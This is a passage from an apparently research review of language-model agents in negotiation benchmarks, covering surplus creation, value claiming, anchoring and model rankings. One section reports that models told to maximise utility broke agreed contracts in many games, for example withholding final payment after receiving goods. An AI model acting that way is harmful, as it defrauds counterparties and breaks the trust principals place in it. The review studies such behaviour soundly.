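Clyman (1995), in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, argued that no measure of joint performance can work in every setting, because every measure has some settings in which it makes a particular distribution the correct one. Negotiators then have an incentive to act against their own interests to score well. In the example, both the original sum and the product imply that Alder should accept F instead of E, even though Alder would lose 2 points and Birch has no money to compensate it. Distance to the frontier does not rank E against F if no other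 deal is better for both firms. But for deals short of the frontier, the distance again depends on each side's scale.

The objection matters little where money can change hands and both sides value a dollar equally, because changing the price then leaves the joint surplus the same. But it applies to the welfare score that Cosentino and colleagues obtain by adding the buyer's and seller's normalised payoffs. Each side has its own randomly drawn weights and its own scale, so a price cut generally raises the buyer's score by a different amount than it lowers the seller's. A higher total may therefore reflect a different price rather than a better package.

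Balakrishnan, Patton and Wilken later proposed data envelopment analysis, a method that compares each case with the best cases in the sample and doesn't require fixed weights for the different outcomes. Its weakness for testing agents is that the best cases in a poor sample still get the maximum score.

A payoff table may also leave out something negotiators want. Clyman and Tripp (2000), in *Discrepant Values and Measures of Negotiator Performance*, warned that researchers can mistake good performance for poor performance, and the reverse, when negotiators' values differ from the ones being scored. A person who accepts $5 less to avoid lying has not necessarily bargained badly. For an agent, the relevant values are its principal's, so the score is accurate only to the extent that the payoff table supplied by the principal or researcher reflects those values.

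### The other side's view of the negotiation

One value that payoff tables usually omit is how the other side feels afterwards. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked students, community members and practitioners what mattered to them in negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation theorists sorted into four groups:

- feelings about the outcome itself
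- feelings about oneself
- feelings about the process
- feelings about the relationship

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu turned these groups into a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, and a further study confirmed the four-part structure.

These feelings can affect later earnings. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports a two-round experiment in which negotiators with greater subjective value after the first round did better in the second, individually and jointly, even after controlling for first-round economic results. First-round subjective value also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same partner again, whereas first-round economic performance did not. An agent that claims a large share in one negotiation may therefore cost its principal money in the next, and a one-round benchmark cannot detect this loss.

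The inventory is awkward to use with AI agents because it asks about a person's feelings. Researchers can give it to a human counterpart or to the principal on the other side, but a language model's answers would need separate validation. Zhu and colleagues instead had language models judge each agent's reputation from the transcripts, and checked those judgments against human annotations. For each standard deviation increase in an agent's reputation relative to its opponent's, its share was about 1.8 percentage points lower. This is a correlation, and the study had no second round to test whether a better reputation later made up for the smaller share.

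### What a comparison has to control

An agent's share of the surplus depends on its role and whether it speaks first, as well as on its skill. The model that Zhu and colleagues used to rank agents implies that two equally skilled agents haggling over a service quote would divide the surplus about 62% to 38% because of their roles alone. Speaking first instead of second would lower an agent's share by about 7.5 percentage points. If a study always tested its agent in the stronger role, the role's advantage would look like skill. Zhu and colleagues therefore had every agent face every opponent in both roles and balanced who spoke first.

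Researchers also need to control for opponents, because an agent can take 70% of the surplus from opponents that concede easily and 45% from tougher ones. If researchers change the agent's instructions and its opponents at the same time, they cannot tell which change raised its share. Average shares in a tournament also depend on which models take part, since adding a weak model gives every other model an easier opponent.

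Running both versions of an agent on the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.8 across scenarios, this cuts the standard error of the difference by more than half compared with running each version on its own set of scenarios.

Repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent evidence. Suppose a study runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,000 negotiations then contain about as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 208 independent ones. A standard error calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be less than half the correct size. Researchers can correct it by clustering the negotiations by scenario. If a few opponents each appear many times, the calculation also has to account for correlation between negotiations with the same opponent.

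Mirror-play, which pairs a model with a copy of itself, can measure value creation but not skill at value claiming. The two copies' shares average 50% however tough the model is, while their joint surplus can rise or fall. If a change in instructions moved the split from 55–45 to 65–35 in the seller's favour, that would show only that the change helps sellers more than buyers. Zhu and colleagues therefore used mirror-play to compare pairs of models with pairs of students on joint surplus, and cross-play, which pairs different models, to rank the models competitively. Cross-play is also needed to show that an agent creates value with other partners, because a high joint surplus in mirror-play may depend on both sides having the same habits.

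### TERMS-Bench: separating the causes of a poor result

Even a well-controlled average does not explain why an agent earned little. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing the opposing language model with a simulated counterpart. A formula chooses the counterpart's offers, acceptances and walk-aways from its hidden reservation value, urgency and bargaining stance, and a language model only puts these moves into words. Because the researchers know everything about the counterpart, they can calculate how well an agent could have done against it.

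They tested 13 language models on the same 1,800 price negotiations, balanced by role and first speaker. A deal could benefit both sides in 1,200 of them and was impossible without a loss in the other 600. For the feasible negotiations, the main score separates closing from claiming:

average share, counting impasses as zero = deal rate × average share per deal

The table shows five of the models and an agent that follows a simple rule: with each offer, it concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation value. Belief error measures how wrong an agent's stated estimates of the counterpart were. Violations include offers outside the permitted prices and breaches of the agent's own reservation value.

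| Agent | Deal rate | Share per deal | Share per negotiation | Belief error | Negotiations with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
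| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | n/a | 0% |

Doubao has the highest deal rate of any model but earns much less than Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 leads per deal and Claude Opus 4.6 leads per negotiation, so the ranking depends on whether impasses are counted, although the gap per negotiation is small relative to the statistical uncertainty. Grok 4.20 has the most accurate beliefs about its counterpart but only a middling share. In the 600 infeasible negotiations, the 13 models almost always correctly avoided a deal. Only Qwen3.6-Plus reached one, in a single negotiation (0.17%).

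Zhang and colleagues then varied what the agents knew. In one condition, an agent received the best possible estimate of the counterpart's hidden characteristics at each round. In another, it received the true characteristics. The improvement from receiving the best estimate measures what the agent lost through poor inference. The further improvement from receiving the true characteristics measures the loss from the uncertainty that remained even with the best estimate. The remaining gap between the fully informed agent and the calculated best strategy measures the agent's failure to act on what it knows. This failure accounted for 98% of GPT-4o-mini's total gap. For Claude Opus 4.6, poor inference accounted for 18% of the total gap, remaining uncertainty for 53% and failure to act on what it knew for 29%.

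Another comparison varied whether the counterpart's messages gave useful clues to its stance. All 13 models earned less when the messages gave such clues, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available surplus. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as agents conceding too much to warm messages and reacting badly to pressure.

TERMS-Bench covers only price, so the joint surplus in each feasible negotiation is fixed. It can measure how well agents close deals and claim value, but not whether they find better packages. Its main score also treats a given share of the surplus the same whether the surplus is small or large. The calculated best strategy is best only against the benchmark's simulated counterpart. The ranking of 11 models stayed much the same in a variant based on Amazon price histories, with a correlation of 0.90, but that variant used the same formula for the counterpart.

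In multi-issue negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues assess each new offer by measuring how far the agent moved towards what it believed the other side wanted, and whether it also gained on its own main priorities. Logrolling requires both. The gain measure counts all of the agent's main priorities equally, so an offer can score well even if the agent loses on the issue that matters most to it.

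### Evidence that an agent raised both the surplus and its share

To support this claim, a study has to report each side's average surplus per negotiation, for the agent and for a baseline, with impasses counted as zero. The joint surplus and the share follow from these figures. Suppose three new agents replace the same baseline agent, with the same opponents, scenarios and roles:

| | Own surplus | Other side's surplus | Joint surplus | Own share |
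|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $24 | $24 | $48 | 50% |
| Agent X | $34 | $14 | $48 | 71% |
| Agent Y | $33 | $22 | $55 | 60% |
| Agent Z | $32 | $25 | $57 | 56% |

Agent X has the highest payoff and the highest share, but its entire $10 gain came from the other side. Agent Y raised both the joint surplus and its share, but $2 of its $9 gain came from the other side. Agent Z also raised both, and was the only agent to leave the other side better off. A study that reported only payoffs or shares would rank the three agents in the opposite order from one that reported joint surplus.

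The study also has to report the deal rate separately for feasible and infeasible scenarios, and state the outside options, since every surplus depends on them. Each change needs a confidence interval that accounts for repeated scenarios and opponents. For the other side's surplus, the interval has to be narrow enough to rule out a loss that would matter to the other principal. Finding no statistically significant fall doesn't rule out such a loss, because a small study could miss a large fall.

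## How off-the-shelf agents agree easily and lose joint surplus

In a multi-issue negotiation, an agent must work out what the other side cares about, make offers, trade concessions and decide when to accept. Agents that run on off-the-shelf models, with no training on a bargaining reward, nearly always reach a deal, but their deals usually leave a substantial part of the possible joint surplus unclaimed.

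### Inferring the other side's priorities

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, built 40 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and each issue had five possible settings. Each agent had a private table dividing 100 points among the issues, and a reservation value of 30 points. The two sides weighted two of the issues differently, so they could trade concessions on them. They had directly opposed interests on another issue, wanted the same outcome on another, and cared little about the last.

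The negotiators came from two model families, which Li and colleagues do not name. After each negotiation, the researchers put a model in a negotiator's position, showed it the transcript and asked it to infer the other side's preferences. It identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and the issue on which the two sides agreed only 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the other side's reservation value were off by 22.9 points on average.

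Some of these errors came from projection, the assumption that the other side wants what one wants oneself. To test for it, the researchers gave the same transcript to a reader who had not taken part in the negotiation, and changed only the reader's own payoff table. The reader identified a party's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched that party's priorities, but only 51.6% of the time when the researchers inverted the table, so its own interests affected its answers. Projection misleads when the two sides have different priorities, and logrolling depends on such differences. All of these answers came from one model, so other models may project less.

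### What agents do when they know

Cosentino and colleagues told some agents the other side's priorities, so those agents did not have to infer them. Buyers and sellers with randomly drawn priorities negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, trade-in value, model, interior and warranty. Both sides ran on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Across four conditions of 100 negotiations each, the researchers varied whether neither side, one side or both received a list sorting the other's priorities into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to demand something in return for whatever the other side needed most.

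Informed buyers took in the information they were given, and by the middle of the negotiation they named the seller's main priorities in their written reasoning with more than 70% accuracy. In the results below, a party's payoff is 0 for the worst feasible contract and 1 for its ideal contract.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Sum | Impasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
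| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both sides raises the sum of the two payoffs by less than 5%. Informing only the seller raises the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowers the seller's by 0.044. The evidence for the buyer's gain is stronger, because the gain is about three times its standard error and the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open model. Informing the seller again raised the buyer's payoff, by 0.070, and lowered the seller's, by 0.016.

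The payoffs appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If each impasse counts as 0 for both sides, informing the Qwen seller lowers the sum of the two average payoffs from about 0.95 to 0.87. The buyer's average stays at about 0.56, while the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31. With DeepSeek-R1, the impasse rate barely changed, so the buyer still gains when impasses are counted this way. The information did not help the seller in either case, but whether it raised the total depends on the model and on how one counts impasses.

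Qwen buyers had the advantage even when nobody received a list. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not charge for it, and the final price was on average within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. Price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility, so a higher price was an obvious thing to ask for in return.

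### Concessions without a return

Cosentino and colleagues scored each revised offer on their two measures, concession and own gain, to see where the trades broke down. Both measures use the changes in the offer's terms, with numerical terms such as price rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Concession adds up the changes towards what the agent believes the other side wants, on terms the agent mentions in its reasoning, and ignores changes in the opposite direction. Own gain averages the changes on the agent's main priorities, counting gains as positive and losses as negative.

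Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price, and cuts its price by 0.10. The seller's own two priorities are a high price and late delivery. If it also moves delivery later by 0.30, its concession is 0.10 and its own gain, averaged over its two priorities, is (−0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.10, so it has proposed a trade. If it leaves delivery unchanged, its own gain is −0.10/2 = −0.05, and it has made a concession without asking for anything in return.

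When agents made a concession, their own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had a list of the other's priorities, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Both Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 sellers accommodated the buyer, and they seem to have used the list mainly to choose what to give away. Qwen buyers tended to hold back what the seller wanted, while DeepSeek-R1 buyers tended to offer it.

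People often take turns making concessions, and the own-gain measure would miss a concession that the other side reciprocates in its next offer. But the sellers' low final payoffs make it unlikely that buyers later reciprocated their concessions.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried a simple fix. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to give, something to ask for and a package combining the two. This template did not reduce the average distance to the Pareto frontier. With both sides informed, the distance was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. Without information, it was 0.084 without the template and 0.095 with it. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear improvement either.

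In one exchange, the buyer offered to settle the down payment at 15% in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller said it could include the accessories but needed the trade-in back at $5,000. Each proposal is a sensible trade on its own, but the second removes the $7,000 allowance the buyer wanted from the first.

Impasses among informed Qwen agents rose from 13% to 20% with the template. This is weak evidence that the template increases impasses, because the rate for uninformed agents without a template also varied between experiments, from 13% in the first to 5% in the second. Training and more elaborate scaffolds can reduce the loss of surplus in some settings.

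### The pull of the first price

In 123 negotiations over sedans, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price was only weakly related to either side's priorities and followed the first price anyone proposed much more closely. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to settle near whatever number comes up first, though they report no coefficient for the relation between first and final price. If the agents had been logrolling, the final price would have reflected how much each side cared about it. A buyer who cared mainly about price would have got a low one and given way on delivery or colour.

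The correlation does not prove that the opening price caused the final price, because the researchers did not assign opening prices at random. An agent that bargains hard might both open high and finish high.

If anchoring is the cause, it would mainly affect how the two sides split the surplus when both value a dollar equally. In the car purchases, they value a dollar differently, so a price stuck near the opening figure can also block a trade that would have benefited both.

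### Easy agreement and poor deals

Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations, and 96.2% ended in agreement, after about six turns on average. Only 0.7% of the deals, or one of 154, were on the Pareto frontier. The average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available, and in 76.6% of deals the agents missed the best setting on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

Deception does not explain much of the lost surplus. Agents instructed to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5% of the joint value, while agents allowed to misrepresent them lost 21.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 4.8 percentage points.

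To judge how bad these figures are, Li and colleagues enumerated all 3,125 possible packages in each scenario and averaged over those that both sides would accept. Agents that picked an acceptable deal at random would be expected to get this average.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best setting on the shared-interest issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

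Compared with the baseline for each deal's own scenario, the negotiators kept 3.7 percentage points more of the joint value, a small but statistically clear improvement. They did no better than chance on the other two measures. A deal that falls even one point short fails the frontier test, so the failure on the shared-interest issue is more informative.

In AgenticPay, a benchmark of purchases, deliveries, rides and rentals, Liu and colleagues found larger losses despite timeout rates of only 0.6% to 8.2%. The average joint surplus ranged from 57% of the maximum for InternVL3-38B to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These percentages are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' figure, which seems to include points below the reservation values and so would understate the proportion of surplus lost. In the 120 of AgenticPay's 160 tasks that involve several buyers or sellers, the maximum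 is based on the best possible pairing, so some of the shortfall may come from the wrong parties dealing with each other.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better than GPT-5.4 at reaching the frontier, but its lead nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues also required a reasonably even split. They therefore treat losing surplus and dividing it unevenly as separate failures.

An uneven division is not a failure for the principal who receives more. But the AgenticPay results come from mirror-play, in which one model plays both sides, so the imbalance cannot reflect a difference in skill between models. It seems to depend on role, and the stronger role differs by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 45.6 as a buyer and 37.8 as a seller, while Qwen3-VL-32B scored 23.1 as a buyer and 30.8 as a seller. Sellers did worse in the car purchases, but that is therefore not a general feature of language models.

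### Newer models and uncertain contracts

The most recent models in this group of studies did well when they knew what each contract was worth. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer and a caterer negotiating an 11-week supply contract. In the two environments without uncertainty, the researchers could find the exact Pareto frontier by checking every possible contract, and several pairs of models reached deals on or near it.

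Results were worse when ingredient prices, spoilage and deliveries to the caterer varied a lot. In one of these two environments, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, compared with seven of the nine in the other. Each average covers just three negotiations. The frontiers in the uncertain environments are estimated from sampled contracts, so the distances to them are less exact.

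A contract can deal with uncertainty by stating what happens if something goes wrong. For instance, the customer might pay less after a short delivery, or the caterer might make up the missing dishes the following week. Such contingency clauses could have raised both sides' payoffs, but the models did not include them unless the researchers prompted them to. Even then, the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

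The models also did worse than a simple concession rule, and the gap grew with uncertainty. An agent following this rule starts with an ambitious target, lowers it towards its outside option as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets the current target. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the researchers ran it with many outside options and plotted the best contracts it reached, but plotted an average for each pair of models.

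Depending on the model, customers had passed over a better feasible offer in up to 27.8% of their deals, and suppliers in 13.7% to 31.5%. Accepting too early was therefore only part of the problem, since an agent can also lose by turning down a good offer and later accepting a worse one.

### Concessionary models and demanding Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people and with purpose-built programs. Groups of three players traded coloured chips over nine turns through structured offers, without free-text messages. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone and served as money, while each player had private values for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, moving it from the first to the second creates $0.70 of surplus.

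The players were 216 people, two language models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values, updates those probabilities after each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

Bayesian groups achieved 74% to 80% of the maximum surplus, depending on the number of chip colours. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro groups achieved 42% to 45%. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other language models usually accepted. They sometimes offered five chips for one or proposed trades at a loss. People tended to propose equal numbers of chips.

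The Bayesian agents created more total surplus than people or language models did, although each agent pursued its own gain. Each group contained only one type of player, so the extra surplus did not come from the other types. When a proposal was refused, the Bayesian agents lost only a turn and learned something about the other players' values. They made demanding proposals but accepted any offer that left them better off. The language models agreed easily, but an early trade could use up chips that a player needed for a better trade later.

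These results do not show that tough bargaining generally enlarges the surplus. Qian and colleagues wrote the Bayesian agents specifically for this game and did not test them in games with language models. They also tried two later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which could not reliably propose valid trades.

### Accommodation, planning and anchoring

One explanation for these losses is the assistants' habit of giving way, described earlier. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue, caution and an aversion to uneven outcomes all contribute to generous offers, but they did not test these causes. A habit of giving way fits the car sellers' behaviour, but the prompts in that study also pushed towards agreement. They included the line "Making a deal is important!" and a reminder that any deal above the reservation value was better than none, so part of the generosity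 may come from the instructions.

The supply-contract experiments give further reason for doubt. In a separate test, the models had to carry out ready-made contracts with a partner that kept its side of the bargain. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* reports that they broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived. The models were told to maximise their own utility, and they were not accommodating when they could gain by breaking a promise.

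Accommodation also explains who gets the surplus better than it explains why some of it is lost. If the seller in the running example agrees to fast delivery just because the buyer wants it, the joint surplus rises by $20 even though the seller gets nothing in return. Accommodation loses surplus when a concession costs one side more than it is worth to the other, as the warranty does, or when an agent accepts a poor package instead of looking for a better one. Among the Qwen agents, informing both sides brought deals closer to the frontier while the seller's payoff slipped, as we would expect if sellers were making concessions worth more to buyers than they cost to provide, and getting nothing in return.

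Weak planning over several turns is a better explanation for the lost surplus. It would explain why informed agents still missed the frontier, made trade proposals that undid each other, traded chips early and left out contingency clauses. But the case for it rests largely on ruling out alternatives, since none of these experiments improved planning alone and measured the effect. The weakness also seems to vary greatly between models. In TERMS-Bench, failure to act on available information explained nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall but less than a third of Claude Opus 4.6's.

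Poor inference about the other side's priorities also contributes, though how much is unclear. Telling both car negotiators each other's priorities cut the distance to the frontier by more than a third. But when Li and colleagues split their negotiations by how accurately the agents understood each other, the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. Anchoring on price, if it is real, would explain some of how the surplus is divided but little of why it is lost when the parties can transfer money freely.

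The finding that an agent does not benefit from knowing the other side's priorities comes from tests of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Agents in the other four studies were not told the other side's priorities, so those studies do not show whether newer models would use this information better.

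## How model strength affects the surplus and its division

If agents lose joint surplus because they plan and infer poorly, stronger models should lose less of it. Stronger models may also get better prices, which would raise their own share without increasing the total. "Strength" means general capability, which researchers usually judge by a model's age, size or place in its developer's product range.

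### Joint surplus between copies of one model

Zhu and colleagues considered 326 models for PieArena. They dropped any that responded unreliably, agreed to a site purchase even though the two sides' requirements were irreconcilable, or failed to complete a valid job-offer negotiation in all six trial runs. This left 20 models, and the set became 13 after they removed unstable, slow and near-duplicate models and added new releases. They collected more than 25,000 transcripts.

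In mirror-play, each model negotiated 20 times with a copy of itself over a short-term consulting job. The six terms included start date, office, salary and signing bonus. The candidate valued a signing bonus more than the same amount of salary, so the recruiter could offer a larger bonus in return for a lower salary.

GPT-5 reached 96.0% of the largest possible joint surplus, compared with 87.4% for the 23 pairs of business students. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Six models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5, at 80.0%. Opus 4.5 came out after GPT-5, and Anthropic describes it as its frontier model at the time, so general strength does not guarantee a high joint surplus.

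The scaffold that tracks the negotiation and plans each round raised Opus 4.5 to 90.3%. Six of the 13 models improved significantly, and with the scaffold none did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which did best without the scaffold, barely changed.

These figures cover only negotiations that ended in a valid deal. With the scaffold, average efficiency per deal across all 13 models rose from 85.8% to 91.6%, but the number of deals fell from 240 to 222 out of 260. If each failure counts as zero, average efficiency falls from 79.2% to 78.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed all 20 of its negotiations without the scaffold but only 12 with it. Opus 4.5 went from 19 deals to 20, so it improved on either measure. Some failures may be clerical, because a deal counts only if both agents write down identical terms.

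Zhu and colleagues also tested the scaffold's two parts on 12 of the models. Tracking alone significantly improved three of them, and adding planning raised the number to six. This is some evidence that agents lose surplus because they plan poorly, though it again covers only completed deals.

### Ranking models by their shares

In cross-play, each model faced the other 12 in three scenarios: a job offer with seven terms, the licensing deal and the haggle over a service quote. Each pair played each scenario six times in each arrangement of roles, so every model took part in 432 negotiations without the scaffold and 432 with it.

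The ranking adapts the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which estimates players' skill from wins and losses, to shares of a surplus. For a negotiation between models A and B, it adds up the influences on the division and converts the total into a share:

η = skill of A − skill of B + speaking-order effect + role effect

A's expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η))

The expected share is 50% when η is zero and approaches 100% as η grows. Actual shares vary around this value according to a beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 100%. Zhu and colleagues fit all the negotiations at once, choosing the skills and effects that make the observed shares most probable. GPT-5's estimated skill is 0.222, and that of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 is −0.357. With the order and role effects set to zero, GPT-5 should get 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.579)), or 64%, against ERNIE.

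Zhu and colleagues do not say how their ranking treats impasses. Excluding impasses would favour agents that hold out for a large share and often fail to close. With the scaffold, Grok 3 averaged 54.1% of the surplus in the deals it closed, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 50.1%. But Grok 3 closed only 86.8% of its negotiations, while Opus 4.5 closed 94.7%. If impasses count as zero, their average shares are almost equal, at 47.0% and 47.4%.

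The table sets each model's efficiency in mirror-play beside its rank in cross-play.

| Model | Efficiency | Rank by share | Efficiency with scaffold | Rank by share with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 1 | 97.0% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 7 | 94.8% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 6 | 94.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 3 | 94.1% | 9 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 90.2% | 10 | 93.8% | 8 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 5 | 96.2% | 2 |
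| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% | 2 | 93.4% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% | 11 | 86.0% | 11 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% | 13 | 89.1% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 9 | 89.5% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 8 | 90.3% | 6 |
| o4-mini (high) | 78.0% | 12 | 86.0% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 4 | 86.0% | 7 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, with 0 meaning no relationship. Without the scaffold, the squared differences between each model's two ranks add up to 202, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 202 ÷ (13 × 168) = 0.45. This is not statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.56 with only 13 models.

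Gemini 2.5 Flash weakens the relationship between efficiency and share the most, since it ranks last for efficiency but fourth for share. Without it, the correlation is 0.65. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first for share in the job-offer scenario, the one most like the mirror-play case, although only two models created less surplus there with their own copies. The correlation for that scenario alone is 0.25. When every model uses the scaffold, the overall correlation is 0.79, but the sample is too small to establish that the scaffold strengthened the relationship.

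These correlations give no sign that models that create more value claim less of it. They cannot show that strength causes models to create or claim more value, because the models differ in many other ways and several in the middle of the ranking are too close to separate. The ranking also leaves out the joint surplus. Zhu and colleagues do not report its size for each model in cross-play, so a highly ranked model may have enlarged it, reduced it or left it unchanged.

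GPT-5 also bargained with business students. In a property sale with a fixed surplus of $200,000, it took 60.3%, but it was always the buyer, so part of its lead may come from that role. In the job offer, students played both roles and had just been coached on multi-issue bargaining. They took 53.8% against GPT-5 with the scaffold, with a 95% interval of 44.5% to 62.9%, so neither side had a clear advantage.

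### Stronger models in a supply contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a game with a known best outcome. A seller supplies goods at a cost of $30 each to a buyer that resells them for $60 each. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40.

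The quantity determines the joint surplus, and the payment divides it. The last unit ordered costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best quantity is thus the expected demand, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The joint surplus is then about $2,161 with high demand and $961 with low demand. If a high-demand buyer settles for 60 units, the surplus drops to about $1,795, or 83% of the maximum. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between 40 and 80.

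As a benchmark, Liang and Xu calculated an equilibrium for each version of the game. In equilibrium, the parties agree after 1.25 rounds on average and achieve nearly all of the surplus. Private information causes little loss of surplus because a deal can benefit both sides whichever type of buyer the seller faces.

In 2,160 mirror-play negotiations, the models agreed 98.9% of the time. Efficiency rose with the model's tier in its provider's range:

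| Tier | Efficiency, with impasses as zero | Rounds | Deals that lost money for a party | Efficiency after discounting for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% | 65.4% |

Two old models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, account for most of the baseline tier's shortfall. They reached 84.6% and 89.8%, while the tier's third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 98.7%, as much as Alibaba's flagship. The two old models also signed most of the loss-making contracts, and they are the only two of the nine that do not reason at length before answering. The evidence therefore fits a threshold better than steady improvement with model strength, although the test cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of model generation.

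The factors in Liang and Xu's design together explain only 7% of the variation in efficiency between negotiations. Tier accounts for 66% of that explained variation, or about 5% of the total.

### The 21–34% lost to delay

The last column of the table includes a reduction in profit for delay. The researchers gave each party a discount factor, the fraction of its profit that it keeps for every round after the first. A party with a factor of 0.9 keeps 81% of its profit from a deal in the third round, and one with 0.4 keeps 16%.

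When both discount factors were 0.9, the models reached 95.2% of the best possible surplus before discounting and 74.7% after it, a loss of about 21 percentage points. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, they reached 95.0% before discounting and 61.2% after it, a loss of about 34 points. These are the smallest and largest losses that Liang and Xu report. The benchmark loses far less because its parties settle in the first or second round.

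With this penalty for delay, the flagship models lose their advantage over the baseline models because they take longer to reach their better contracts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max averaged 3.75 rounds and ends up with 50.8% of the possible surplus, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.45 rounds and keeps 79.3%.

The loss is hypothetical, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. Each round might cause a loss that large if, for example, a human had to approve every offer.

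### Who gets the surplus in the supply contract

In mirror-play, buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These figures show how the models divide the surplus between buyer and seller. To compare skill at claiming surplus, the researchers paired the three flagship models with each other. The table gives the buyer's share in each pairing, with mirror-play on the diagonal.

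| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest flagship against other providers, where it averages 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer. But that average includes purchases from Qwen, which keeps the smallest share as a seller, whoever the buyer is. Qwen's own average against other providers leaves these purchases out, because Qwen buys from Qwen only in mirror-play, where a model bargains with its own copy. Against every seller, Qwen gets a larger share than the other buyers do. Averaged over both roles and all three opponents, including each model's own copy, Gemini gets 55%, GPT-5.2 49% and Qwen 46%.

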